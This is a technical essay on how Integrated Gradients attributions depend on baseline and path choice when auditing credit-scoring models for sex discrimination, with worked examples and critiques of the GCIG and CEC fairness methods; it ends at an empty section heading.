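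An auditor who only wants to know whether the model uses sex directly can change each applicant's coded sex, leave everything else alone, and measure the change in score. This amounts to running IG with a baseline that matches the applicant in everything but coded sex. Because only sex differs, completeness means that IG attributes the whole change in score to it. The test does not detect the use of proxies for sex, because their values stay the same.

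### How much the baseline changes results

In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured sensitivity to the baseline on 500 ImageNet photographs, using the image classifier ResNet18. They tested IG, an earlier variant called Guided IG, and their own Spectral IG. Both variants replace the straight-line path. Their score, DiffID, combines two tests that track the classifier's confidence, one as pixels are removed in order of attribution and the other as they are added in that order. A higher score means that the attributions better identified the pixels that affected this confidence.

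| Method | Zero baseline | Mean baseline | Blurred baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Switching from a zero baseline to a blurred one nearly doubled IG's score. Each method did best with a different baseline, even on the same classifier and photographs. Kim and colleagues fairly present the results as evidence that their method is robust to the baseline, but the table also shows that its advantage over IG falls from 0.189 with the zero baseline used in their main experiments to 0.010 with a blurred one.

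The effect of a baseline can also depend on the network. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, tried twelve baselines on two image classifiers, EVA-02 and ResNet101, and measured, among other things, how well the highlighted pixels overlapped with the object in the picture. Replacing the black baseline with uniform noise cut the overlap by 31% on EVA-02, but on ResNet101 it gave the best overlap of all twelve. Gaussian noise cut it by about three quarters on EVA-02 and hardly changed it on ResNet101. Only the constant baselines, such as black, white or the mean colour, gave similar overlap on both networks.

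This experiment tested a modified version of IG that divides up each change in output according to the squared gradients and never multiplies by the feature's distance from the baseline. Unlike IG, it can therefore give nonzero attributions to features that match the baseline, so its results for constant baselines may well understate how much IG would vary.

Results from images are a poor guide to credit data, and the evidence on tabular data is older and more limited. Haug and colleagues tested IG and three other attribution methods on five tabular datasets. One was COMPAS, which covers 7,214 criminal defendants and comes from a tool for predicting reoffending that is known for bias against Black defendants. For IG, they trained small networks with one hidden layer, replaced the most highly attributed features with random noise, and measured how far accuracy fell. No baseline was best in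 every case, but constant, blurred, Gaussian and average baselines generally did well, while uniform noise and maximum distance baselines often did no better than choosing features at random.

Constant baselines may have done well partly because of how the data was prepared. Haug and colleagues standardised the continuous features, so if their constant was zero, it was also each feature's mean. The result therefore doesn't support using a zero baseline when a lender feeds raw values in dollars and years into a network.

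Sometimes the baseline seems to matter little. Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, trained a network to detect depression from the brain recordings of 140 people. IG ranked the 19 recording channels in much the same order with different baselines. The paper describes the alternative to the zero baseline as Gaussian noise in one place and as a baseline specific to each subject in another. If it was Gaussian noise, the stable ranking is not very surprising, because the recordings were standardised and both baselines were centred on the mean. The sizes of the attributions could also change while the ranking stays the same, and a group comparison depends on those sizes.

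### Why benchmarks cannot pick the best baseline

Most benchmarks that could be used to choose a baseline need a baseline of their own. They remove the features with the largest attributions and check whether the output falls, and each removed feature has to be replaced with something.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, examined how much this second choice matters by running a deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods and varying what replaced the deleted pixels. They used over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet50 classifier, and found that the ranking of the methods changed substantially with the replacement. They also proved that the problem arises even in linear models. There, IG is among the optimal methods if the test replaces features with zero, but if it adds uniform noise instead, the optimal methods are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad,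 which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

Two valid tests of feature importance can disagree because they measure different things, and each favours the attribution method that measures the same thing. For example, let F = 3x₁ + x₂, with an input of (1, 5). Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5, so x₂ looks more important. IG with a zero baseline gives the same ranking, with attributions of 3 and 5. But the same amount of noise moves the output three times as far when added to x₁ as when added to x₂, so x₁ looks more important on this test. The gradients, 3 and 1, match this ranking.

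The same circularity affects comparisons between baselines. When Sturmfels and colleagues tested several baselines on 1,000 photographs, training samples and uniform noise did best overall, but the blurred baseline did equally well when the test deleted pixels by blurring them. The DiffID scores in the earlier table have the same weakness, so they are much better evidence that IG's output depends heavily on the baseline than that blurring is the right choice.

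Picard and colleagues suggest that a good replacement should remove information without producing an input unlike the training data. None of the existing replacements they tested did both. Realistic replacements tend to put information back. In their example, a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and a generative model used to fill in the deleted background adds more snow. Similarly, replacing an applicant's income with a plausible guess from job title and postcode would put back some of the information about income.

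One proposed baseline is an artificial image built for each network so that the activity feeding into its last layer is zero. This improved the trade-off, but the images look very different between networks. That would be a drawback for an auditor comparing two versions of a credit model, because the baseline would change along with the model.

Retraining the model without the deleted features avoids testing it on inputs unlike its training data, but it can fail when features overlap. Sturmfels and colleagues describe a model that uses one of two closely correlated features and ignores the other. An accurate attribution method would give all the credit to the feature the model uses. If a tester deleted that feature and retrained, the new model would use the other one and do just as well, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the attributions were bad.

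Cui and Fan reject deletion tests and propose judging attributions by how closely they match the change in output they are meant to explain. This is a reasonable check on the calculation, but like any completeness check, it cannot be used to choose a baseline.

### Starting from the question

Higgs and colleagues see a benefit in having to name a baseline, because it makes clear what the input is being compared with. Other methods often use a baseline too, but leave it unstated. Multiplying each feature by its gradient, for instance, implicitly compares the input with zero. In one of their experiments, on a simple chaotic weather model, these attributions explain departures from an all-zero state that the system never visits. With IG, readers can at least see the baseline and object to it.

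This seems right to me as far as it goes, and it suggests choosing the baseline by deciding on the question first.

| Question about an applicant | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Why does the score differ from a typical applicant's? | A sample of all applicants |
| What separates this declined applicant from people the lender approved? | A sample of approved applicants |
| What puts the score above or below the cut-off? | Applicants whose scores are at the cut-off |

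The second row follows *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, which explains slides with tumours by comparing them with tumour-free slides. The third resembles a 2020 proposal by Izzo and colleagues, reviewed by Haug and colleagues, to place the baseline on the model's decision boundary. For a general comparison of groups, a sample of all applicants is probably the easiest baseline to defend, although its makeup depends on who applies to that lender.

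An analyst can choose a baseline that produces the result they want. In the example of the model that adds 1 for men, a lender that used a woman as the baseline could truthfully report that sex contributed nothing to any woman's score. Fixing the baseline before computing any attributions, and publishing its value for every feature, makes this much harder to do unnoticed.

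## The straight-line path and its alternatives

IG moves every feature from the baseline to the applicant at the same pace. An auditor could instead raise income first and change everything else afterwards, or take any other route between the same endpoints. Sundararajan and colleagues use the name path methods for all methods that add up gradients along such a route. If γ(α) is the imaginary applicant at position α, the attribution to feature i is

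∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(α))/∂xᵢ × dγᵢ/dα dα

The second factor is the speed at which feature i changes at that point. On a straight line this speed is always xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which gives the IG formula. All paths give the same total attribution, but they can divide it differently among the features.

### How the path divides an interaction

Suppose a lender's score is f = income × group, where income runs from 0 to 1 and group is 0 for women and 1 for men. Income raises the score only for men. The score rises from 0 at a baseline of (0, 0) to 1 for a man with an income of 1.

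The gradient for each feature equals the value of the other. On the straight line, both gradients rise steadily from 0 to 1 and average 1/2, so each feature gets an attribution of 1/2. If the path raises income first, group is still 0, so income's gradient is 0 and its attribution is 0. Group then rises from 0 to 1 while income is at 1, so group gets the full attribution of 1. If the path raises group first, income gets the full attribution instead. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, draw the path for this function inside a square. The attribution to the feature on the horizontal axis is the area under the path, and the attribution to the other feature is the area above it. A suitable path can therefore produce any split between the two extremes.

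A woman with the same income has a score of 0, and both of her attributions are 0 on all three paths.

| Path | Man's attribution to income | Man's attribution to group | Gap in income attributions between the man and the woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Income first | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Group first | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This model has a double standard, since it rewards income only for men. But an auditor who raised income first and looked only at the attributions to income would find no gap between men and women. So the path determines how much of an interaction is attributed to the protected attribute and how much to income.

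The choice of path matters only when features interact. If the logit is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, each feature's attribution is the change in its own term, whatever the path. The choice of path cannot affect an audit of a logistic regression without interaction terms if the auditor attributes the logit. It can affect attributions of the probability, because features can interact there even when they don't in the logit.

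### The case for the straight line

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the simplest path and the one that preserves symmetry. Two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the output, like two co-borrowers' incomes in a model that uses only their sum. A method preserves symmetry if symmetric features that start at the same value and end at the same value always get equal attributions. Their theorem states that IG is the only path method that does this for every function. In the proof, they take a path on which one of the two features has a higher value than the other for a stretch, and construct a symmetric model whose output changes only during that stretch, so the two features get unequal attributions.

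Lerma and Lucas found a gap in this argument. The requirement covers only features that start equal and end equal, so a method can use a straight path in those cases and a curved path in all others and still satisfy it. They admit that their example of such a method is artificial and see no reason to abandon straight lines.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap by adding affine scale invariance, the condition that attributions stay the same when a feature's units change, say from dollars to thousands of dollars. A change of units can make any feature that moves start at 0 and end at 1, so the symmetry requirement applies much more widely. Among paths on which no feature reverses direction, only the straight line satisfies both conditions.

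Symmetry is a debatable requirement for a fairness audit because it treats income and sex as interchangeable when they play the same mathematical role, while the law does not. An auditor who believes that a bonus given only to men is entirely due to sex has a reason to choose a path that raises income first, which assigns the whole interaction to sex.

A second claim in the original paper needed correcting. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity and implementation invariance and always give an unused feature zero. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that this claim relied on a theorem about cost sharing, where more demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. A model's score can fall as a feature rises, so the theorem does not apply to models.

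Lundstrom and colleagues' counterexample uses a path that doubles back. In the income × group example, such a path could raise income, raise group, lower income, lower group, and then raise income and group again. Attributing along this path satisfies all four conditions but gives income −1 and group 2, even though raising either feature never lowers the score. They repair the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which rules out negative attributions if the score never falls as features move towards the applicant's values. For models with smooth gradients, the methods that satisfy all the conditions are then exactly the averages over paths that never double back. IG is one of infinitely many such methods.

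### Averaging over every order

The best-known of these averages is the Shapley–Shubik method. It changes one feature at a time from the baseline's value to the applicant's, repeats this for every possible order of the features, and averages the results. For income × group, averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1/2, the same as IG.

IG and Shapley–Shubik give different attributions for min(x₁, x₂). Suppose a lender caps a loan at the smaller of two limits, one based on income and one on collateral. The baseline has limits of (0, 0) and the applicant has limits of (1, 3), so the cap rises from 0 to 1. On the straight line, the income limit is always the smaller one, so IG gives it the full 1 and gives collateral nothing. Shapley–Shubik raises the limits one at a time and averages over the two orders. The first limit to rise has no effect because the other is still 0, so the second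 gets all the credit, and the average is 1/2 each. Sundararajan and colleagues call it somewhat subjective to prefer either result. IG identifies the limit that constrains the loan, while Shapley–Shubik reflects that the applicant needed both.

The difference matters more when comparing two people. Suppose a man has limits of 1 for income and 1.02 for collateral, and a woman has 1.02 and 1. Both can borrow 1. IG gives all the credit to income for the man and all of it to collateral for the woman, while Shapley–Shubik gives income and collateral 1/2 each for both people. The lender uses the same formula for both applicants, and they are similar enough to look like an ideal matched pair, yet IG shows the largest possible gap between them. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that IG can be hypersensitive in this way for networks with ReLU or maximum functions. If a model's gradient changes smoothly,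 a small change in the applicant can cause only a proportionately small change in the attributions.

IG also gives more credit to features that enter a formula at a higher power. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, with both features measured from the baseline. IG gives x₁ 100/101 of the total, while Shapley–Shubik gives each feature half. They find IG's division more equitable, but it could mislead in an audit. If a lender's score is income² × group and a man has an income of 1, IG attributes 2/3 of his score to income and 1/3 to group. If the score is income × group, IG attributes half to each. Yet being male matters just as much under both formulas, because he scores 1 and a woman with the same income scores 0.

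Exact Shapley–Shubik values take a lot of computation. Twenty features have about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, and even with shortcuts the computation grows exponentially with the number of features. Exact computation would probably be practical for a sample of applicants and a small credit model with twenty features, which have about a million combinations, but not for an image with thousands of pixels. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any single attribution method is best, since researchers have shown that no cost-sharing rule has every desirable property.

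### Applicants who could not exist

A straight line from a female baseline to a male applicant passes through inputs that are 30% or 50% male. It can also pass through combinations of values that no real applicant has, such as the average of a student's and a pensioner's records. These inputs are off-distribution, meaning they are unlike the model's training data, so that data does not directly constrain the gradients there.

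Suppose one lender's score is income × group and another's is income × group². Group is always 0 or 1 for real applicants, so the two models give every real applicant the same score. But for a man (group = 1) with an income of 1, IG attributes 1/2 to group in the first model and 2/3 in the second. Implementation invariance does not rule this out, because the two models' scores differ when group is between 0 and 1. Two networks trained on the same data could differ in this way by chance.

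Shapley–Shubik gives 1/2 for both models because it never uses a value of group between 0 and 1. It can still create unrealistic people by mixing the baseline's values with the applicant's. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that such combinations could distort attributions.

*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse, 2026) compares a straight path with one that passes through the genotypes of real people, using a network that predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and 1,654 genetic variants. The gradients were on average 2.5 times as large on the straight path, and their variance from step to step was almost ten times as high. The variant rankings from the two paths had a correlation of 0.41 and shared only 38 of their top 100 variants.

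This problem could be worse for a smaller or less typical group. The training data contains fewer of its members, so it constrains the gradients around them less. The paths from a majority-like baseline to minority applicants are also longer and pass through more mixtures of majority and minority characteristics. The attributions for that group could then be noisier, or wrong in a consistent direction, even if the model scores its members accurately.

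This is still a hypothesis, though a simulation by Niwarthana and colleagues gives it some indirect support. They planted 30 variants that caused a disease partly through interactions, then tested how well IG found them. On a scale where chance scores 0.018 and a perfect result scores 1, IG scored 0.31 with 2,000 training subjects and 0.11 with 200. But they varied the size of the whole training set, not one group's share of it, and a network trained on 200 people may have learned less about the causes. A more direct test would train several copies of a credit model from different random starting points. The hypothesis would gain support if the copies gave each person similar scores but their attributions varied more for one group than for others.

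### Paths designed for images

Most alternative paths aim to remove noise from explanations of images. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, trace some of this noise to large gradients where the output hardly changes, the pattern that Miglani and colleagues also found. Their method, Guided IG, chooses its path as it goes:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient for every feature.
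2. Among the features that have not yet reached their final values, select those with the smallest absolute gradients, typically the lowest 10%.
3. Move only those features towards their final values.
4. Recompute the gradients and repeat until every feature has arrived.

This path can stray far from the straight line. Anchors limit how far it strays by dividing the line into segments and running the procedure separately on each, so the path must return to the line at the end of every segment.

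*Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) introduced Blur IG, which starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. The method needs no separate baseline, but the maximum blur must be strong enough to remove the information in the image.

Kapishnikov and colleagues scored these methods by how well the highlighted pixels matched regions people had marked. A random ranking scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

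| Method | ImageNet photographs | Open Images photographs | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| IG | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Blur IG | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.830 |
| Guided IG | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG with 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |

Guided IG did best on photographs but much worse than IG on retinal scans, until anchors kept its path near the straight line. An edge detector, which ignores the model, beat IG on Open Images, so a high score on the test may show only that a method outlines objects well.

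Guided IG has a further problem with tabular data, because its path depends on the units of each feature. Suppose a score is income + 0.5 × group + income × group, the baseline is (0, 0), and a man (group = 1) earns $100,000. If the lender records income in units of $100,000, his income is 1, and the gradients at the baseline are 1 for income and 0.5 for group. Group has the smaller gradient, so Guided IG moves it first and gives it an attribution of 0.5. If the lender records income in dollars, income's gradient is only 0.00001, so income moves first and group gets 1.5. IG gives group 1.0 in both cases. This problem hardly arises for images, because pixels share a common scale. Standardising the features would put them on a similar scale, but the attributions would then depend on how the auditor standardised them.

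An adaptive path also breaks linearity, because adding two models together can change the path. The path can differ between two applicants, which may create a gap between their attributions.

Neither of the coarse-to-fine methods is useful for tabular data. Blurring a row of loan features makes no more sense for a path than it does for a baseline. Spectral IG, from Kim and colleagues, uses a matrix decomposition to add the main structure of an image before its fine detail. For a single row of features, that decomposition has only one component, so the path is the same straight line that IG uses. Kim and colleagues note that the straight line is not guaranteed to be faithful to the model.

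### Paths that follow the data or the model

Manifold methods try to keep the path among realistic inputs. Manifold IG trains a generative model to learn what the data looks like, then follows the shortest path through that learned space. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) reports that the method also requires retraining the classifier on the generative model's reconstructions. That would be a serious drawback for an auditor, who needs to explain the model the lender actually uses.

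Salek and Enguehard's own method, Geodesic IG, explains the original model. It measures distance by how much the model's output changes, so the shortest path, or geodesic, avoids regions with large gradients where it can. When there are few features, the method samples points around the baseline and the input, connects each point to its nearest neighbours, and gives each connection a length based on the gradients along it. It then finds the shortest route through this network and adds up the gradients along that route. Images have too many features for this, so the method instead uses optimisation to bend the straight line away from large gradients.

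One test of Geodesic IG masked the most highly attributed pixels in 100 photographs and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. Geodesic IG scored 0.27, IG 0.21 and random attributions 0.16 (higher is better). Geodesic IG took about 840 seconds per image, compared with one second for IG. A second test used synthetic data with only two features, which is closer to tabular data. Geodesic IG scored 0.531 and IG 0.487, where random attributions score about 0.30 and the maximum is 0.60. Guided IG scored only 0.361, which is another reason to doubt that its results on photographs apply to tables.

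A geodesic path cannot always prevent positive and negative attributions from cancelling, although Salek and Enguehard also argue that it does. For example, if a model subtracts debt from income, the baseline is (0, 0), and an applicant has an income of 2 and a debt of 1, then every path gives income an attribution of 2 and debt an attribution of −1. These partly cancel, as they should, because debt lowers the score.

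*FRInGe*, a 2026 method, removes the need to choose a baseline input by using a prediction that gives every class the same probability as its reference. It finds the shortest route from the model's prediction for the real input to this reference. It then changes the input in small steps so that the model's predictions roughly follow that route, and adds up the gradients. Across six image classifiers, its clearest improvement was on one of several measures, Magnitude Aligned Scoring, and it was competitive on the others.

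For a loan model with two outcomes, the reference would be a 50% chance of approval, which is not very neutral if the lender approves 90% of applicants. FRInGe allows other references, but each applicant's path would still end at a different imaginary person, so two applicants' attributions to income would be relative to different incomes. The limits on step size also don't keep sex at 0 or 1.

In *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a generative model that turns random noise into realistic images. They run it backwards from the real image to find a matching noise image, then run it forwards and add up the classifier's gradients along the way. In one test on small photographs, they deleted the pixels with the highest attributions and measured the classifier's remaining score, where lower is better. Their method scored 0.456 and IG with a fixed baseline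 scored 0.670, although the results varied widely.

Most of that improvement may come from the starting point. When Zhang and colleagues gave ordinary IG the same noise image as its baseline, its attributions were about as faithful as those from their curved path. Their theory predicts this, because the ideal version of their path is a straight line. The intermediate images are also partly noise, so the method does not keep the path among realistic inputs. Zhang and colleagues suggest continuous tabular data as a next step and note that categorical features, which would include sex, may need special treatment.

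### Paths through real people

The observed-cohort method that Niwarthana and colleagues developed for genetic data is the easiest of these to imagine using in a lending audit. It takes a real person as the baseline, connects everyone in the training data to their most similar neighbours, and finds the shortest chain of people from the baseline to the person being explained. It then adds up the gradients along the short straight segments between people in the chain, and averages the results over several baselines. Everyone in the chain must share every value that the two endpoints have in common, so a feature that is the same at both ends gets zero attribution.

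In the simulation with 2,000 subjects, the cohort path scored 0.57 at finding the planted variants, compared with 0.31 for IG. When the variants' effects simply added up, the scores were 0.62 and 0.61, as expected if the path matters only when variants interact. On the real Parkinson's data, the researchers replaced the top-ranked variants one by one and measured how quickly the prediction fell. The cohort path scored 0.39 and IG 0.48, where lower is better. A Shapley method that filled in missing values from real people also scored 0.39, so the same improvement was possible without a special path.

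The method does not preserve symmetry, because two variants with the same role can change at different points in the chain. The segments between real people still contain imaginary ones, so a chain from a woman to a man would pass through a half-male person somewhere. The method also needs enough similar people to build a chain, and it uses a straight line when it cannot find a suitable one. In a lending audit, this would probably happen more often for a small group, whose members have fewer close neighbours. An auditor could then be comparing cohort paths for one group with straight lines for another, and should report how often the method used a straight line for each group.

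The experiments described here tested whether a method highlighted the right pixels or variants. None compared attributions between demographic groups, and a method could highlight the right features more often overall while making its errors more unequal between groups.

For an audit of tabular data, two simple calculations are probably more useful than an elaborate path. For each applicant whose sex differs from the baseline's, the auditor can run the test of changing only coded sex twice, first with all other features at the baseline's values and then with them at the applicant's. Neither run uses a value between the two codes for sex. In the example that showed Guided IG's sensitivity to units, the two runs give 0.5 and 1.5, while IG gives 1.0. The difference between the runs, 1.0, is the interaction between sex and the applicant's other features, which the auditor can report separately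 instead of using a path to divide it among the features.

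## Shared and group-specific baselines

An auditor who compares people from different groups must also decide whether to use the same baseline for both groups. Separate baselines compare women with the average woman and men with the average man, so any difference between those two averages shows up in the attributions, even if the model treats everyone alike. They can still seem fairer, because they compare each person with their own group.

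Popoola and Sheppard have published one method that uses group-specific baselines and another that uses a shared baseline. In March 2026, they introduced Group Counterfactual Integrated Gradients (GCIG), which explains one person relative to each group's average and counts the difference between the explanations as group-dependent reasoning. In May, they introduced Counterfactual Explanation Consistency (CEC), which explains two matched people relative to the same baseline. In the May paper, they call group-specific baselines a confound but do not cite the March paper.

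### GCIG: one person, two baselines

GCIG needs a baseline for each combination of group and true outcome, such as women who repaid. Each baseline is the average of those people's features. The procedure for one person has three steps:

1. Compute IG from each group's baseline for the person's own outcome. A man who repaid gets one set of attributions relative to the average man who repaid, and another relative to the average woman who repaid.
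2. Divide each set by its length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared attributions. This keeps the signs and relative sizes of the attributions but discards their overall size.
3. For each feature, take the variance of the two results, then take the length of the list of variances.

If n(x; b) is the normalised set of attributions for person x relative to baseline b, the score is

V(x) = ‖Var(n(x; b₀), n(x; b₁))‖

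where the bars stand for length. The score for a model is the average of V over everyone. A developer can also add this average to the training loss as a penalty. Popoola and Sheppard combine it with a penalty for unequal error rates, and call the result FairX.

The person's features, including sex, stay the same and only the reference changes, so the score measures how the explanation would change if we compared the same person with a different group.

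### CEC: two people, one baseline

CEC starts by comparing a person with a counterpart from the opposite group. Regime B is one of four possible results.

| Regime | Same decision? | Similar attributions? |
|---|---|---|
| A, fully fair | Yes | Yes |
| B, hidden bias | Yes | No |
| C, outcome unfair | No | Yes |
| D, severely unfair | No | No |

The counterpart is a real person from the training data. Popoola and Sheppard decided against changing only the applicant's race, because in a segregated city this could produce a combination of race and postcode that hardly exists. They consider only people from the opposite group with the same true outcome, and pick the one whose financial features are closest after standardisation. An optional distance limit leaves a person unmatched if nobody is close enough.

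Two incomes illustrate the choice of baseline. An applicant from group 0 earns $60,000, and the matched applicant from group 1 earns $62,000. The groups' average incomes are $50,000 and $55,000, respectively. If the model weights income the same way for everyone, each person's income attribution is proportional to their income minus the baseline income.

| Baseline | Applicant earning $60,000 | Match earning $62,000 | Difference |
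|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's own average | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| $50,000 for both | 10 | 12 | −2 |

With separate baselines, the income attribution is 3 higher for the person who earns less. The paper says the baselines cause the whole difference, but by its own formula the incomes contribute −2 and the baselines +5. With a shared baseline, the difference is −2.

CEC therefore uses one baseline for the pair, the average of people with the same group and outcome as the person being explained. For person x and match y, the score is

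CEC(x, y) = ½ ‖n(x; b) − n(y; b)‖

The score runs from 0, when the normalised attributions are identical, to 1, when they point in exactly opposite directions. As with GCIG, it can serve as a measure or as a training penalty.

### Testing GCIG on a model that ignores group

A simple check for any measure of group-dependent reasoning is to apply it to a model that has none. The calculations below are not in either paper.

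For a linear model with weights w and no group term, the attributions from the two baselines are w × (x − b₀) and w × (x − b₁), feature by feature. They differ by w × (b₁ − b₀), which is zero only if the group averages agree on every feature the model uses. The CEC paper calls this same term spurious. In the income example, GCIG would give the first applicant an attribution of 10 from one baseline and 5 from the other, and the difference of 5 comes entirely from the baselines.

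Suppose the model adds income and savings, both in standardised units, so w = (1, 1). The group averages are b₀ = (0, 0) and b₁ = (1, 0), so on average the groups differ in income but not in savings.

| Person (income, savings) | Attributions from b₀ | Attributions from b₁ | Distance after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (1, 2) | 0.32 |
| (20, 20) | (20, 20) | (19, 20) | 0.03 |
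| (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | 2.00 |

The model applies one formula to everybody, yet GCIG reports a gap for all three people. The gap is largest for the person whose income lies between the two averages, because that income is above average for one group and below average for the other. (The (20, 20) applicant is unrealistic, but shows how the gap shrinks with distance from the baselines.)

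Training on this penalty could also favour a model that relies entirely on income, the feature that differs between the groups. If the model drops savings, the person at (2, 2) gets attributions of (2, 0) and (1, 0). These are identical after normalising, so the gap disappears.

GCIG can miss a double standard as well. In a contrived example, a feature z is 0 for everyone in one group, and −1 or +1 equally often in the other. The model's score is

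F = job × (1 − z²) + income × z²

The model scores the first group only on years in the job and the second only on income. But z averages 0 in both groups. If the groups also have the same average income and years in the job, their baselines are identical, so GCIG computes the same attributions twice and reports no gap.

### Sensitivity to context

A defender of GCIG could cite Popoola and Sheppard's survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which describes GCIG as a test of sensitivity to "group-level distributional context" rather than of the effect of changing a person's protected attribute. Leaving out the normalisation, they give w × (b₁ − b₀) as the quantity that GCIG penalises in a linear model, and they treat this penalty as what the method should do. In their view, it discourages reliance on features whose typical values differ between groups with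 the same outcome.

In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) also advise choosing the reference to fit the question. In one of their examples, a moving company's model recommends only men who are good lifters. Of the applicants, 90% are men and 50% are good lifters. For a man who lifts well, a Shapley method that uses these applicants as references attributes 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting. The model requires both features equally, but being male receives a smaller attribution because most of the other applicants are also men.

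"Why did she score higher than the average woman?" and "why did she score higher than the average man?" are different questions, and both can have correct answers. It is a mistake to call the difference between the answers unfair reasoning, because if men who repay earn more on average than women who repay, the answers will differ for any linear model that uses income.

Reducing reliance on such features may still be a reasonable policy, since they carry information about group membership. But the survey also says that these features produce group-dependent reasoning "without legitimate predictive justification", and w × (b₁ − b₀) doesn't measure how well a feature predicts repayment. Income could predict repayment equally well within each group and still be penalized.

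Completeness implies that, for any model, the totals of the two sets of attributions differ by F(b₁) − F(b₀), whoever the applicant is. In a linear model, this is the gap between the two groups' average logits among people with the same outcome. So before normalising, GCIG divides a difference in average scores among the features. This is useful, but it is closer to a measure of outcome fairness than of procedural fairness.

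### What CEC's theorem assumes

CEC avoids this problem because a shared baseline adds no difference between group averages. Popoola and Sheppard support the choice with a theorem, which they say shows that a consistent baseline isolates discrimination. If the gradient for a feature is roughly constant along both people's paths, the theorem states that their attributions to it differ by

(x − y) × gradient

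where x and y are the two people's values. The baseline cancels out.

But the proof must use the same gradient for both people, because both paths start at the same baseline and a gradient that stays constant along each path is therefore the same on both. A model that weights income differently for the two people violates this assumption. The theorem thus covers only pairs for whom the model weights the feature equally, so there is no difference in weighting to isolate.

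To see what happens otherwise, let g and h be the average gradients along the paths to x and y. The attributions are (x − b) × g and (y − b) × h, and a little algebra, which is not in the paper, gives their difference as

(x − y) × g + (y − b) × (g − h)

The first term comes from the difference between the people, and the second from the difference in how the model weights the feature. The baseline drops out only when g and h are equal, so it affects the result whenever the model weights the feature differently for the two groups, which is what an auditor is looking for.

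For example, suppose a model computes the logit as F = 0.01 × income × (1 + male), where income is in thousands of dollars and male is 1 for men and 0 for women. Each thousand dollars of income adds 0.02 to the logit for men and 0.01 for women, so a man and a woman who both earn $60,000 have logits of 1.2 and 0.6. When explaining the man's prediction, CEC requires the baseline to be the average man with the same outcome.

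| Baseline income | Man's attribution to income | Woman's attribution to income | Woman's attribution to sex | CEC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.29 |
| $50,000 | 0.2 | 0.15 | −0.55 | 0.61 |
| $60,000 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.50 |
| $80,000 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.7 | 0.55 |

The man's attribution to sex is always zero because the baseline is male. Although the model and the two applicants are the same in every row, the gap in income attributions goes from 0.2 to zero and then changes sign, and the CEC score more than doubles between the first two rows. When both people earn exactly the average, the income attributions don't show the double standard on income.

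Economists face a similar problem when they study wages. They often divide a pay gap between two groups into a part explained by differences in characteristics, such as education, and an unexplained part, where employers pay differently for the same characteristics. Oaxaca and Ransom (1999), in *Identification in Detailed Wage Decompositions*, showed that the contributions of categorical variables to the unexplained part depend on an arbitrary choice of reference group, while their contributions to the explained part do not. Similarly, measuring a continuous variable such as age from 18 instead of from birth changes how much of the unexplained gap is attributed to age, but not the total unexplained gap. In the lending example, the two logits likewise always differ by 0.6, but the baseline determines how much of that difference is attributed to income and how much to sex.

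### How normalising can create a gap

Both methods divide each person's attribution vector by its length so that people with large attributions don't dominate the comparison. This makes the comparison less reliable for people close to the baseline, because their attributions are small and can easily change direction.

In the earlier example, the model adds income and savings, and the baseline is (0, 0). Suppose one person is at (0.1, −0.1) and the match is at (−0.1, 0.1). They differ by only a fifth of a standard deviation on each feature, and the model gives both the same logit as the baseline. Their attributions equal their features, so the normalised attributions point in exactly opposite directions and the CEC score is 1, the maximum. Adding 2.1 to each income and 1.9 to each savings value moves both people away from the baseline, to (2.2, 1.8) and (2, 2). The difference between them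 is unchanged, but the score falls to 0.05.

Popoola and Sheppard accept that a model that treats groups identically can get a score above zero because matched people differ slightly. The quality of the match doesn't bound this residual, although they say it does. In the example, moving the first two people closer together, to (0.001, −0.001) and (−0.001, 0.001), still gives a score of 1.

The paper also proves that the score is above zero for almost any model that weights a feature differently for the two people. But the score is above zero for almost any real pair even under a model with no double standard, so a positive score is weak evidence of one.

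In another paper, *MESD* (March 2026), Popoola and Sheppard argue that explanations for different individuals should differ because the individuals have different features. They therefore compare how stable each group's explanations are when the inputs change slightly, rather than the explanations themselves. Stability is a separate question from whether the model applies the same criteria, but their argument is also an objection to CEC's comparison of pairs whenever the match isn't exact.

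### GCIG's results

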